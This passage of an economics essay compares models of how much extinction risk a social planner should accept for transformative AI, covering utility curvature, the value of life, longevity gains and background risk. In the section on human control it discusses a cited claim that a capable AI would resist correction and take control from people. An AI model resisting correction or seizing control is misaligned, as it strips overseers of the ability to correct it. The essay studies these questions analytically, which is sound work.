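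At γ = 2 the cause is different. All that AI can add is worth about 0.001% of the future. In one set of cases, the planner faces an immediate risk of 0.003%, and the task is to find how much later risk she would accept on top. The immediate risk already outweighs everything AI can add, so the answer would have to be a negative probability. This result is real but conditional on the utility function, under which the planner refuses an AI that is 99.997% safe.

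The rising hazard accounts for the rest of the "no TAI" labels. As the calculation above shows, these stand for very small thresholds.

"TAI" means that the planner builds at any level of the risk, and it also has more than one cause. With γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 1%, welfare is finite without AI but infinite with it, so any chance of survival justifies building. With log utility, the cause can be more ordinary, because a failure in year 50 comes late enough that the planner would build even if extinction were certain then. "Not defined" applies when welfare is infinite both with and without AI, so neither can be called larger.

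| Label | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No TAI | Welfare without AI is infinite, with AI finite | γ = 0.7, ρ = 0.2%, certain extinction at any date |
| No TAI | An assumed risk exceeds the whole gain from AI | γ = 2, immediate risk of 0.003% |
| No TAI | The hazard rises with consumption and the threshold is close to zero | γ = 1.5, ρ = 3% |
| TAI | Welfare with AI is infinite, without AI finite | γ = 0.7, ρ = 1%, immediate risk |
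| TAI | The failure comes late enough to accept even if certain | Log utility, ρ = 5%, failure in year 50 |
| Not defined | Welfare is infinite either way | γ = 0.7, ρ = 0.2%, immediate risk |

One group of entries seems to be mislabelled. For the hazard that levels off, Growiec and Prettner write "no TAI" at γ = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.2%, reasoning that welfare without AI is infinite and so any hazard makes AI the worse choice. But with AI growth of 30%, utility grows at 9% a year, so welfare with AI is also infinite for any hazard up to 8.8% a year, and the correct label would be "not defined". At a discount rate of 1%, the neighbouring entry has the planner accepting a hazard of 8.5% a year, and a slightly more patient planner would be unlikely to accept none.

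None of this affects the main case, where every sum is finite, but it makes the number of "no TAI" entries a poor measure of how often a sensible planner would refuse to build TAI.

### AI under human control

All these cases compare a world in which AI has taken over with one that grows at 1.75% a year. Yet the four-step tree contains a third outcome, in which AI arrives and people stay in charge. Growiec and Prettner describe that outcome as free of existential risk from AI, with growth that is faster than without AI but not explosive. In their welfare calculation, however, they give it the same 1.75% growth as a world without AI. The calculation therefore leaves out the benefit of AI under human control, and refusing to let AI take over gives the same result as refusing to build it.

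The omission matters because moderate acceleration would give a planner with bounded utility a good part of the benefit of AI. At γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, 5% growth gives her 38% of the gain from 30% growth, and 10% growth gives her 66%. The next table shows how much extinction risk she would accept to build AI that stays under control, and how much she would then accept to hand over control and get 30% growth. The handover columns assume that AI under control is safe.

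| Growth under human control | γ = 1.5: building | γ = 1.5: handing over | Log utility: building | Log utility: handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75% | None | 0.28% | None | 45% |
| 3% | 0.05% | 0.23% | 3.5% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.11% | 0.17% | 8.7% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.18% | 0.10% | 20% | 32% |

If controlled AI were safe and gave growth of 5%, the planner would build it but refuse to let AI take over at any risk above 0.17%. Having this middle option strengthens the case against a takeover and removes the case against building AI. Which effect matters more depends on whether people could keep control.

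Growiec and Prettner doubt that the middle option would last. They argue that explosive growth requires machines to do every essential task, including making high-level decisions in business, politics and war. As long as people make those decisions, the speed at which they decide limits everything else. They expect firms and countries that remove people from the process to outcompete those that don't. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, had already described the technology as a filter after which civilisation "will either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish".

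Growth will certainly be slower if people approve every decision than if machines make them all. But it does not follow that people must lose the power to interfere, which is the paper's definition of a takeover. Shareholders can dismiss a company's managers without approving each purchase. The conclusion that people would lose this power depends on the paper's separate claim that a capable AI would resist correction because correction would get in the way of its goals. That may well be true, but it is a claim about AI systems and not about what growth requires.

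Their own growth theory also leaves some room for human control. They cite Growiec's earlier result that fully automating either production or research is enough for explosive growth. If automating research is enough, it is not obvious why machines must also take over political and military decisions. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys the growth models and traces their different predictions to how easily machines can replace people, bottlenecks in production and how new ideas arise. Who holds power is a separate matter in such models. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a path on which people remain the intellectual peers of AI agents and work alongside them instead of being displaced, but only if institutions and technology develop in the right way.

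The argument from competition applies poorly to the planner because she has no rivals. If she can stop everyone from building AI, she can also forbid anyone to hand control to it. Competition strong enough to force an AI takeover on her would presumably also force her to build AI, so never building it would not be an option.

Even so, at γ = 1.5 the middle option helps only if control is very reliable. Suppose AI under human control gives 5% growth, but people may lose control at the outset, which would mean extinction. The planner builds AI if the chance of losing control is below 0.11%, and otherwise forgoes it as before. Any extinction risk from misuse would count towards the same limit. The paper sets the existential risk of controlled AI at zero, but mentions that AI could design deadly pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier, and people in charge of a powerful AI might use it for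 either. With log utility the limit is 8.7%, so a planner who is less averse to risk could build AI under imperfect control and still reject a takeover.

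## The value placed on survival

At γ = 1.5 and AI growth of 30%, Jones's figure is 14% and Growiec and Prettner's is 0.28%, mostly because the two papers assume different values for life today relative to further consumption.

The family of utility functions that both papers use leaves a modeller two choices. One is the curvature γ. The other is the zero point, the level of consumption at which a year of life is no better than no life at all. Extinction has a utility of zero, so the zero point determines how much people living today have to lose. If C is today's consumption as a multiple of the zero point, the value of a life-year is

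v = (C^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ−1), or v = log C when γ = 1.

Jones sets v to 6, based on what Americans pay for safety, and derives the zero point from it. Growiec and Prettner instead derive v from a zero point they choose.

### Recovering current consumption

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, but they still need a number for current consumption. The paper describes it only as "today's consumption level", and the description published with their replication files doesn't give a figure either.

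The number can be inferred from their tables. Under log utility the break-even risk is (gAI − g0)/(gAI + ρ · log C), where C is the only unknown. For AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, they report a break-even risk of 45.36%. The denominator must therefore be 0.2825/0.4536, or 0.623, so log C is about 10.76 and C is about 47,000.

The same value reproduces the rest of the log-utility column. An entry for γ = 2 in the 2025 version is a stricter test, because the result there is almost inversely proportional to C before a small later risk is subtracted. A C of 47,000 gives exactly the reported figure of 0.000481%, while 46,000 would give 0.000506%. The value of C is still an inference, but anyone can check it by running the replication code.

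The figure of 47,000 looks like US consumption per person in dollars, which Jones puts at about $40,000, or $56,000 in his 2025 paper. The most likely explanation is that Growiec and Prettner entered consumption in dollars a year without dividing it by a subsistence level. If so, their planner treats living on $1 a year as exactly as bad as death, and living on $2 a year as better than death.

Dividing consumption by the subsistence level keeps the choice of units from affecting utility. Without that step, counting consumption in cents would lower the acceptable risk at γ = 1.5 from 0.28% to 0.028%, and counting it in thousands of dollars would raise it to 9.1%.

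### The same gamble on three scales

The next table keeps Growiec and Prettner's other assumptions for an immediate risk: 30% growth with AI, 1.75% growth without it and a 3% discount rate. Current consumption is $47,000 throughout. For each γ, it compares the $1 zero point they appear to use with a subsistence level of $700 a year (a little under $2 a day) and with the zero point that makes v equal to 6.

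| Curvature | Consumption at which utility is zero | Value of a life-year (v) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | $1 | 11 | 45% |
| Log utility | $700 | 4.2 | 66% |
| Log utility | $117 | 6 | 59% |
| γ = 1.5 | $1 | 430 | 0.28% |
| γ = 1.5 | $700 | 14 | 7.6% |
| γ = 1.5 | $2,900 | 6 | 16% |
| γ = 2 | $1 | 47,000 | 0.001% |
| γ = 2 | $700 | 66 | 0.8% |
| γ = 2 | $6,700 | 6 | 7.8% |

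With v at 6, the two papers' results are close. For 30% growth, Jones's own discount rate and baseline growth give 67%, 14% and 6.3%, compared with 59%, 16% and 7.8% here.

Under log utility, the zero point makes little difference, because moving it from $1 to $700 only lowers v from 11 to 4. At γ = 2, the same move multiplies the acceptable risk by 700, because with a zero point of $1, utility nearly reaches its maximum at a very low income. A rise from $1 to $2 a year provides half of all the utility that consumption can provide, and $100 a year provides 99% of it. Someone with $47,000 is practically at the maximum, so AI can add almost nothing to their utility.

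Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are "extremely sensitive to humanity's level of risk aversion". But in their function a higher γ also raises v, the value of life today. Going from log utility to γ = 1.5 lowers the break-even risk from 45% to 0.28%. If v had stayed at 11, the risk would have fallen only to about 10%. The rest of the drop comes from the rise in v to 430. Similarly, when they lowered their realistic γ from 2 to 1.5, the acceptable risk rose more than 200-fold, but it would have only roughly doubled if v had been fixed at 6.

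### How much people pay to stay alive

If v is 430, a year of life is worth about $20 million to someone who consumes $47,000 a year. Forty remaining years are then worth about $800 million, compared with the $10 million that Jones takes from US data. This person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-800,000 chance of dying, whereas Jones's figure implies that Americans pay that much to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance. At γ = 2, a year of life is worth over $2 billion, and the person would pay $1,000 to avoid a chance of about 1 in 90 million.

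The $10 million figure is uncertain, but it would have to be eighty times as large to justify a v of 430. The break-even risk at γ = 1.5 would fall below 1% only if v exceeded about 120, which is twenty times Jones's figure.

A smaller correction does seem necessary, because Jones gets $250,000 a year by spreading the $10 million evenly over forty years, although his planner discounts the future. If people discount their own later years at 3%, forty years count as only about 23, so each is worth around $430,000 and v is close to 11. The break-even risk then falls from 16% to about 10% at γ = 1.5, and from 7.8% to 4.7% at γ = 2. Growiec and Prettner already have a v of 11 under log utility, so their 45% is consistent with the value-of-life data, but their figures for higher curvature are not.

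### Lives below the zero point

Jones's scale also has a fault, because it gives implausibly low value to poor people's lives. This gets worse as the curvature of utility, γ, increases. Utility is zero at a seventh of average US consumption when γ = 2, and at more than a quarter when γ = 3.

The function values life implausibly low even before utility reaches zero. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's point that v probably cannot be less than 1. Being alive for a year includes enjoying that year's consumption, so the year should be worth at least as much as the consumption. At γ = 2, v falls below 1 for anyone who consumes less than two sevenths of the US average, or about $11,000 a year. Growiec and Prettner's assumption that every life above subsistence is better than none is much more credible on this point.

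A single utility curve can satisfy both requirements, but only if γ is low. If utility is zero at $700 a year and v is 6 at $47,000, γ has to be about 1.16, and the break-even risk is 34%. Respecting both the choices of Americans and the worth of poor people's lives therefore makes this planner willing to accept a higher risk.

The alternative is to let curvature change with income. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to today's consumption and has γ = 1.5 above it. With v = 6 at today's consumption, the two pieces join smoothly, and utility stays positive down to $117 a year. The break-even risk is 16%, the same as in the table, because consumption never falls below today's level in either future, so the planner needs only today's v and the curve above it.

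Jones's implausible zero point is therefore harmless as long as everyone consumes what the average American does, but it would matter to a planner who counted poor people separately. Growiec and Prettner's result at γ = 1.5 is less secure, because they calculate v from the shape of the utility curve from $1 to $47,000, and nobody has evidence about most of that range.

### Estimates of curvature

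The value of a life-year does not determine γ. Growiec and Prettner try values from 0.7 to 2, a range they say "comfortably includes" the reasonable estimates. They cite Robert Hall's 1988 work and two 2006 papers, by Raj Chetty and Fatih Guvenen. The three economists studied different behaviour, and their results differ more than that range suggests.

Hall studied how consumers respond to interest rates. High rates encourage people to spend less now and more later, but people with a high γ dislike uneven consumption and hardly adjust. Hall found almost no adjustment and put the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures this response, at around 0.1 or lower. In the utility functions used here, the elasticity equals 1/γ, so his result corresponds to a γ of 10 or more.

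Chetty estimated γ from data on work instead. If the value of an extra dollar fell quickly as people grew richer, they would cut their hours sharply after a pay rise. Labour economists have not found cuts of that size. Chetty concluded that γ is around 1 and that values above 2 are hard to reconcile with how people's hours respond to pay.

Guvenen attributed part of the disagreement to differences between households. Wealthy shareholders adjust their spending readily, with an elasticity near 1, while most other households adjust very little. Figures for total consumption mainly reflect these other households, while figures for saving and investment mainly reflect the wealthy shareholders.

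The choice between these studies greatly changes the break-even risk, even if v stays at 6. On the assumptions in the table, the risk is 59% with a γ of 1 and 0.27% with a γ of 10. The 0.27% figure is almost identical to Growiec and Prettner's 0.28%, so a defender of their verdict could support it with ordinary value-of-life data by taking Hall's estimate at face value.

But at γ = 10 and v = 6, losing 36% of one's consumption is as bad as dying, which hardly anyone believes. Hall's estimate is better evidence of how reluctant people are to move spending between years than of how good their lives are at different incomes. Chetty's method is more relevant to how good lives are, because it estimates what an extra dollar is worth to people who already have more. It suggests a value at the lower end of the range, where the planner tolerates a lot of risk. However, Chetty's data come from ordinary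 wage differences, and the planner needs to know what a dollar is worth to people many times richer than anyone in the data.

### One parameter for three attitudes

γ governs how much people save and how they feel about risks both to their income and to humanity's existence. For later work, Growiec and Prettner suggest Epstein-Zin-Weil preferences, which have separate parameters for saving and risk.

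The usual calculation adds up utility over years and averages it over outcomes, using the same curve for both. An Epstein-Zin planner takes two steps. Each year she looks at the uncertain value V of everything from next year on, and works out the certain value she would accept in its place, her certainty equivalent CE. The parameter a measures her aversion to risk:

CE = (E[V^(1−a)])^(1/(1−a)).

She then combines this certain value with the current year's consumption c. Here ψ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and β is the weight she gives to the future:

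V(now) = [(1−β) · c^(1−1/ψ) + β · CE^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

When a equals 1/ψ, she makes the same choices as she would with an ordinary power function. Otherwise, she can be very reluctant to shift consumption between years, as Hall's consumers are, without being equally reluctant to gamble.

If extinction has a value of zero in this formula and a is 1 or more, any chance of extinction makes the certainty equivalent zero. The planner would then refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction even in exchange for unlimited wealth. That refusal follows from assigning extinction a value of zero, and no observation of people's attitudes to risk supports it. The modeller must therefore still decide how much better life is than extinction, even after separating the two parameters.

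A simplified version shows how much a separate attitude to risk could matter. Suppose the planner first adds up welfare W in each future as before, with γ = 1.5 and v = 6, and then ranks gambles by the average of W^(1−a). Her break-even risk is

δ* = 1 − [W(without AI)/W(with AI)]^(1−a).

At a = 0, she is the ordinary planner and accepts a 16% risk of extinction. She accepts 8.3% at a = 0.5 and 1.7% at a = 0.9. If she likes risk, with a = −1, she accepts 29%. The studies by Hall, Chetty and Guvenen provide no evidence about which a she should choose, because the people in them were making decisions about spending and work that did not endanger everyone else's existence.

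### Humanity's survival and individual lives

One reason to choose a high value of a comes from evolutionary theory. Growiec and Prettner quote Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that successful strategies "should be more averse to aggregate risk than to equivalent idiosyncratic risk". An aggregate risk affects everyone at once, while an idiosyncratic risk affects people independently.

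Suppose a large population would grow by 20% each generation if nobody died early. If each member independently has a 10% chance of dying early, the population still grows by about 8% a generation. If instead there is a 10% chance each generation that everyone dies together, the average number of survivors is the same, but the chance that anyone is left after fifty generations is about 0.5%.

How evolution shaped people's attitudes doesn't settle which attitudes a planner ought to have. But the argument fits the common feeling, which Jones acknowledges, that human extinction would be worse than the same expected number of separate deaths.

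Growiec and Prettner may well be right that the few people who decide about AI are less risk-averse than most, but that is no reason for a planner who cares about everyone's welfare to adopt the preferences of those few.

Someone who thinks survival deserves extra weight can add it directly. Let extinction count as k times the loss of all the welfare humanity would have had without AI, and let G be the gain from successful AI as a share of that same welfare. The break-even risk is then

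δ* = G/(G + k).

At γ = 1.5 and v = 6, G is 19%. This gives the familiar 16% with k = 1, 1.8% with k = 10, and 0.2% with k = 100. Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% corresponds to a k of about 67. Someone who accepts the value-of-life data could therefore still reach their verdict by holding that extinction is about 67 times as bad as the loss of welfare it would cause. The welfare total already includes future generations at a discount, so the premium would have to represent either something else, such as the value of human history continuing, or the weight that people in the far future lose through discounting.

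Growiec and Prettner do not argue for such a premium, and their scale does not imply a consistent one. To match their results, k would have to be 1.7 under log utility, 67 at γ = 1.5 and about 7,400 at γ = 2. There is no obvious reason why a moral view about extinction should become 4,000 times stronger because extra consumption loses its value faster.

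## Longer lives and the dangers that remain without AI

The thresholds so far depend on the assumptions that higher consumption is AI's only benefit and that a world without AI has no extinction risk. Dropping either assumption strengthens the case for AI. AI might cut death rates, and it might protect humanity from nuclear war, pandemics and other existing dangers. Both benefits would add years of life instead of making each year richer, and the ceiling on utility applies to each year, not to the number of years.

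### Why longer lives escape the ceiling

Jones's effective discount rate r is 2%, made up of 1 percentage point for impatience minus the birth rate and 1 point for the death rate. His planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so a lower death rate means there are more people to count in every later year.

At γ = 2, a future spent entirely at the ceiling is worth 7/r, or 350, and faster growth can't raise that figure. If AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, r falls to 1.5% and the figure rises to 467. With 10% growth as well, the future with AI is worth 458, compared with 325 without it, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

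The effect is clearest if consumption stays constant and AI changes nothing but the death rate. The break-even risk is then

δ* = 1 − r(with AI)/r(without AI) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%.

A year of life is worth the same in either future, so curvature and the value of a life-year both cancel out. In the next table, consumption grows at 2% a year without AI. The growth-only and combined figures are Jones's, except those at γ = 1.5. All the other figures follow from his formula.

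| Curvature | 10% growth only | Half the death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| γ = 1.5 | 10% | 26% | 34% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from longer lives. Jones explains that this is because mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person who faces a yearly death rate m and a yearly extinction hazard h survives T years with probability e^(−(m+h)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters to that person. Cutting the yearly death rate by half a percentage point would offset an increase of half a percentage point in the yearly extinction hazard.

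Longer lives would also greatly change the result in Growiec and Prettner's main case. They note that their discount rate can be read as impatience minus population growth. If AI lowered the death rate by half a percentage point, the discount rate would fall from 3% to 2.5%, and the immediate extinction risk their planner accepts would rise from 0.28% to about 17%. In their other reading, the planner averages utility over whoever is alive, so the number of people has no effect and longer lives add nothing.

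### Why patience can justify a 90% risk

Jones also lowers the discount rate, r, to give future generations more weight. He sets impatience net of births at −0.45%, so r is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% if AI halves the death rate. The table shows his results for an AI that immediately brings infinite consumption.

| Curvature | Impatience net of births | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
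| γ = 2 | 1% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 2 | −0.45% | 3.1% | 91% |
| γ = 3 | 1% | 2.6% | 27% |
| γ = 3 | −0.45% | 0.9% | 91% |

If AI's only benefit is higher consumption, greater patience lowers the acceptable risk, as it mostly does for Growiec and Prettner's planner at γ = 1.5. The acceptable risk approaches zero as r does.

If AI also lowers the death rate, most of the gain lies in the distant future. The same half-percentage-point cut that removes a quarter of a 2% discount rate removes ten elevenths of a 0.55% rate (1 − 0.05/0.55, or 91%). The cause is population growth. Jones holds the birth rate per person constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Each person lives only twice as long, but the population is 12 times as large as it would otherwise have been after 500 years, and almost 150 times as large after 1,000 years.

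Jones therefore checks the case where the same number of people are born each year. Doubling life expectancy then eventually doubles the population, and without discounting, a utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. He concludes that the assumption about births isn't important, which is true in that a very large risk remains acceptable, but the limit is much lower than 91%.

The fixed-births case is easy to extend to a planner who discounts. If consumption is constant and the population starts out stable, the break-even risk is

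δ* = 1 − (ρ + m with AI)/(ρ + m without AI),

where ρ is the planner's own discount rate with nothing subtracted for births. Halving a 1% death rate then justifies a risk of 12.5% at a discount rate of 3%, 25% at 1%, and never more than 50%. Patience still raises the acceptable risk, but never above the proportion by which the death rate falls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related case for AI from the years it could add to the lives of people already alive.

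### Whether AI would double the human lifespan

A death rate of 1% a year at every age gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and 0.5% gives 200. But real death rates are very low in youth and double about every eight years in adulthood. Halving the death rate at every age would delay death by only about eight years, because a 78-year-old would then face the same risk as a 70-year-old today. To double the human lifespan, AI would have to slow ageing. Cures for cancer and heart disease, Jones's examples, would not be enough, because people who escaped those diseases would soon die of something else.

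If AI raised life expectancy in Jones's model from 100 to 108 years, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would be 8.5% at γ = 2 and 5.5% at γ = 3. These risks are well above the 4.9% and 1.9% acceptable with growth alone, but far below the 29% and 26.5% acceptable if life expectancy rose to 200 years.

The comparison also assumes that medicine makes no progress without transformative AI. Jones gives ordinary consumption growth to the society that forgoes AI, but keeps its death rate at 1% for ever. Yet the medical uses of AI that he mentions, such as protein folding, drug discovery and reading images, come from systems that cannot do every job. A society could forgo transformative AI and keep these. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, the break-even risk depends heavily on how much they achieve:

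| Death rate without transformative AI | Break-even risk at γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 29% |
| Falls to 0.75% at once | 18% |
| Falls to 0.5% after 30 years | 15% |
| Falls to 0.5% at once | 4.3% |

The threshold in the last row is slightly lower than the original 4.9% because people with longer lives have more to lose. The figures in the third row still favour transformative AI, because they are calculated as if its cures worked from the first day.

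Nobody knows whether narrower AI could slow ageing. It might, because biology is only one field, and a system that designs and interprets experiments needn't run companies or armies. But a system able to replace all biologists could probably replace most other scientists too, and Growiec and Prettner expect that fully automating research would alone cause explosive growth. The large thresholds for longer lives therefore apply only to the part of the medical gain that society cannot get from safer systems.

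### The danger of staying where we are

Extinction from causes other than AI affects the planner's sum in the same way as ordinary death. If it strikes with a yearly hazard h, society is less likely to survive to each future year, and the effective discount rate rises by h. The main comparisons in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner leave this hazard out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which a society that stops developing technology is perfectly safe.

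They distinguish two kinds of danger. State risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology, for example one where nuclear weapons exist and people know how to engineer pathogens. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, for example by switching on an AI whose effects nobody knows. Jones's one-off gamble is a pure transition risk.

Their earlier draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), starts with state risk alone, where the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Society passes through every level in turn, and the total danger from each is its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. If society moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and faces half the danger. If it stops, it faces the same hazard every year until extinction. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower the hazard for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear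 standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This argument doesn't show that the hazard will ever fall. If it stays high at every future level of technology, extinction is certain no matter how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can spend resources on safety.

### How a richer society buys safety

Let A be the most that people could consume with current technology, and x the share they do consume. The rest goes to safety, either as spending or as dangerous products that society does without. Consumption is C = A · x, and the hazard is

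h = k · A^α · x^β,

where k is a constant. A 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by α%, and a 1% cut in the consumed share lowers it by β%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, so that a society which put all of its extra output into safety could always lower the hazard. They also assume that β is above 1, which means that further spending on safety becomes less and less effective.

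Consuming 1% more gives the planner utility in proportion to C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β%, which puts the expected value of the future, V, at greater risk. She balances the two when

C^(1−γ) = β · h · V.

While people are poor, the left side is larger even if they consume everything, so they spend nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as they get richer, while V rises towards its ceiling, so the equation can hold only if the hazard falls. At γ = 1.5, once V is near its ceiling, a fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard.

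The hazard therefore rises and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the turn a "pivot to safety". In this model, the hazard falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The same curvature that makes Jones's planner reluctant to gamble on AI also leads a rich society to spend money on protection.

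In the 2024 simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2% a year, and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, a figure associated with the economist Nicholas Stern. The hazard peaks at a little under 0.2% about 25 years from now, then declines slowly. In the long run consumption grows at only 0.8% a year, because the rest of the growth goes to safety. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

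A society that forgoes transformative AI still grows at about 2% a year, however, which is the case that gives 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's strongest result, that stagnation makes extinction certain, is therefore not an argument against forgoing AI.

Their model can still help estimate how much AI might improve the odds of survival. If AI raised growth in every technology from 2% to 10%, society would spend a fifth as long at each level of technology. The chance of indefinite survival would rise from 65% to at least 92%. A planner who cared only about long-run survival would then accept a one-off extinction risk from AI of up to 1 − 0.65/0.92, or 29%. This figure excludes any benefit from higher consumption itself, but it assumes that AI speeds up safety technologies as much as dangerous ones.

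### When faster growth stops helping

The calculation also depends on transition risk, the danger that comes from developing new technologies. In their January 2025 slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, so speed has no direct effect on the total transition risk. If ζ is above 1, developing many technologies at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, perhaps because people have less time to learn from near misses.

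The safest growth rate then balances the time spent in danger against the danger of moving too fast. This rate may be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive", according to the December 2025 version as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post.

A simple case without safety spending shows why. Suppose that state risk is 0.1% a year, and that transition risk is 0.025% a year at 2% growth and rises with the square of growth. At a growth rate g, each doubling of technology takes 0.69/g years. The extinction risk per doubling is then:

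| Growth per year | Extinction risk per doubling of technology |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% |
| 2% | 4.2% |
| 4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 12% |

As growth approaches zero, the risk per doubling approaches 100%, so some growth is always safer than none. The safest rate here is 4%, and ordinary growth of 2% is safer than the 10% or 30% that transformative AI might bring. According to the December abstract, the safest rate "may easily be high", but whether it is as high as growth with transformative AI depends on a transition risk that nobody has measured.

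Faster growth also loses its advantage if safety does not keep up. In one of their examples, the hazard is proportional to technology and to a policy factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)², where t is calendar time. If technology grows more slowly than 1 + t, the total hazard over time is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, extinction is certain. AI alignment research may be like this policy factor if it takes years that money can't shorten. Competition between countries could have a similar effect, because each would pay for its own safety measures while everyone shared the benefits.

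Other failures depend on the exponents. If β is not greater than α, spending on safety can't keep up with new dangers unless consumption falls to zero, so extinction is certain at any growth rate. Aschenbrenner warned in an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. If γ is below 1, society always tolerates some hazard, and faster growth can even shorten humanity's expected survival by bringing the dangerous years forward.

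*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, presents a further objection that speeding up may not help if present risk is low and the peak from AI is very high. If a society must pass the peak eventually, hurrying still shortens the time it spends there. But the planner here can choose a path that avoids the peak, so her main question is how dangerous that path is.

The danger of stagnation depends on the present level of state risk, meaning the risk that would remain if growth stopped now. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, a reader used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to guess that this risk is between 0.3% and 4% a century. At 0.3%, humanity would survive another 33,000 years on average. Stagnation would still eventually lead to extinction, but a planner who discounts the future at 2% a year would give that little weight.

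### Background risk in the planner's sum

If AI leaves consumption unchanged but lowers the background hazard, each future is worth the yearly utility divided by the discount rate plus the hazard. The break-even risk is

δ* = 1 − (ρ + h after)/(ρ + h before).

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and AI cuts it to 0.01%. At a discount rate of 2%, the planner accepts a one-off risk of up to 1 − 2.01/2.1, or 4.3%. At a discount rate of 0.2%, she accepts up to 30%. The 4.3% figure is close to the 4.9% that Jones's planner accepts at γ = 2 for growth of 10% a year.

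Growiec and Prettner say in a footnote that a small constant background hazard would leave their results qualitatively unchanged as long as the planner discounts the future. That is right if the hazard is the same with and without AI, since a hazard of 0.1% a year would only raise the discount rate from 3% to 3.1%. The footnote does not cover the case where AI lowers the hazard.

A stronger reply is that the risk from AI exceeds background risk by orders of magnitude, so no reduction in background risk could make up for it. Growiec and Prettner cite two estimates that help test this. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Ord puts the chance of extinction at one in six, with AI contributing about 10 points. That leaves about 2 and 7 points for all other risks, or very roughly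 0.03% and 0.09% a year.

Both AI figures are about a hundred times the background risk for a single year, but only about one and a half times the background risk for the rest of the century, because the background risk recurs every year and the planner takes the AI gamble once. The discount rate determines how many years of background risk the planner effectively counts. At 3% the whole future has the weight of 33 undiscounted years, and at 0.2% it has the weight of 500.

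The next table shows the one-off risk she would accept if AI halved the background hazard and changed nothing else.

| Discount rate | Background hazard 0.03% a year | Background hazard 0.09% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 6.5% | 16% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The reply holds at high discount rates. A planner who discounts at 3% would not accept Metaculus's 3% or Ord's 10% risk from AI, even if AI removed all of the background risk. A planner who discounts at 0.2% would accept either, even if AI removed only half of it. The decision changes at a discount rate of about 0.4% if AI removes half of the background risk, and at a little under 1% if it removes all of it.

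Even at 3%, background risk matters more than consumption in Growiec and Prettner's main case. For their planner, the gains from 30% growth justify a risk of 0.28%. Halving the smaller background hazard justifies 0.5% by itself, and the two benefits together justify about 0.8%. With the larger hazard, the total is 1.7%, six times the threshold for growth alone. The planner would still be very cautious, but her main reason for building AI would be protection rather than wealth.

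AI could also increase background risk, for example by making deadly pathogens easier to design. Suppose an AI is certain never to turn on people but raises this risk from 0.09% to 0.12% a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the added risk reduces the future's value by about 1%, more than the 0.28% gained from faster growth, so Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse to build it. If the curvature were the same but the value of a life-year were 6, the gain from growth would be about 19%, and she would build it.

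## Whose welfare is counted

Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, giving less weight to later years. A planner could instead count only people alive today, or give priority to those who are poor, old or ill. An extinction risk that one of these planners would accept can be far too high for another, even if they agree about how AI will affect growth and lifespans.

### People alive today

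In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, asking what would be best for people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people whose birth depends on what we do now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, most of them within decades, and it might find treatments that stop ageing.

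His first model compares building at once with never building. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, the average would be about 1,400 years. Building increases life expectancy if

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40,

so the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. More generally, let m0 and m1 be the yearly death rates without and with AI, and q0 and q1 the quality of a year of life in each case. Then

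δ* = 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

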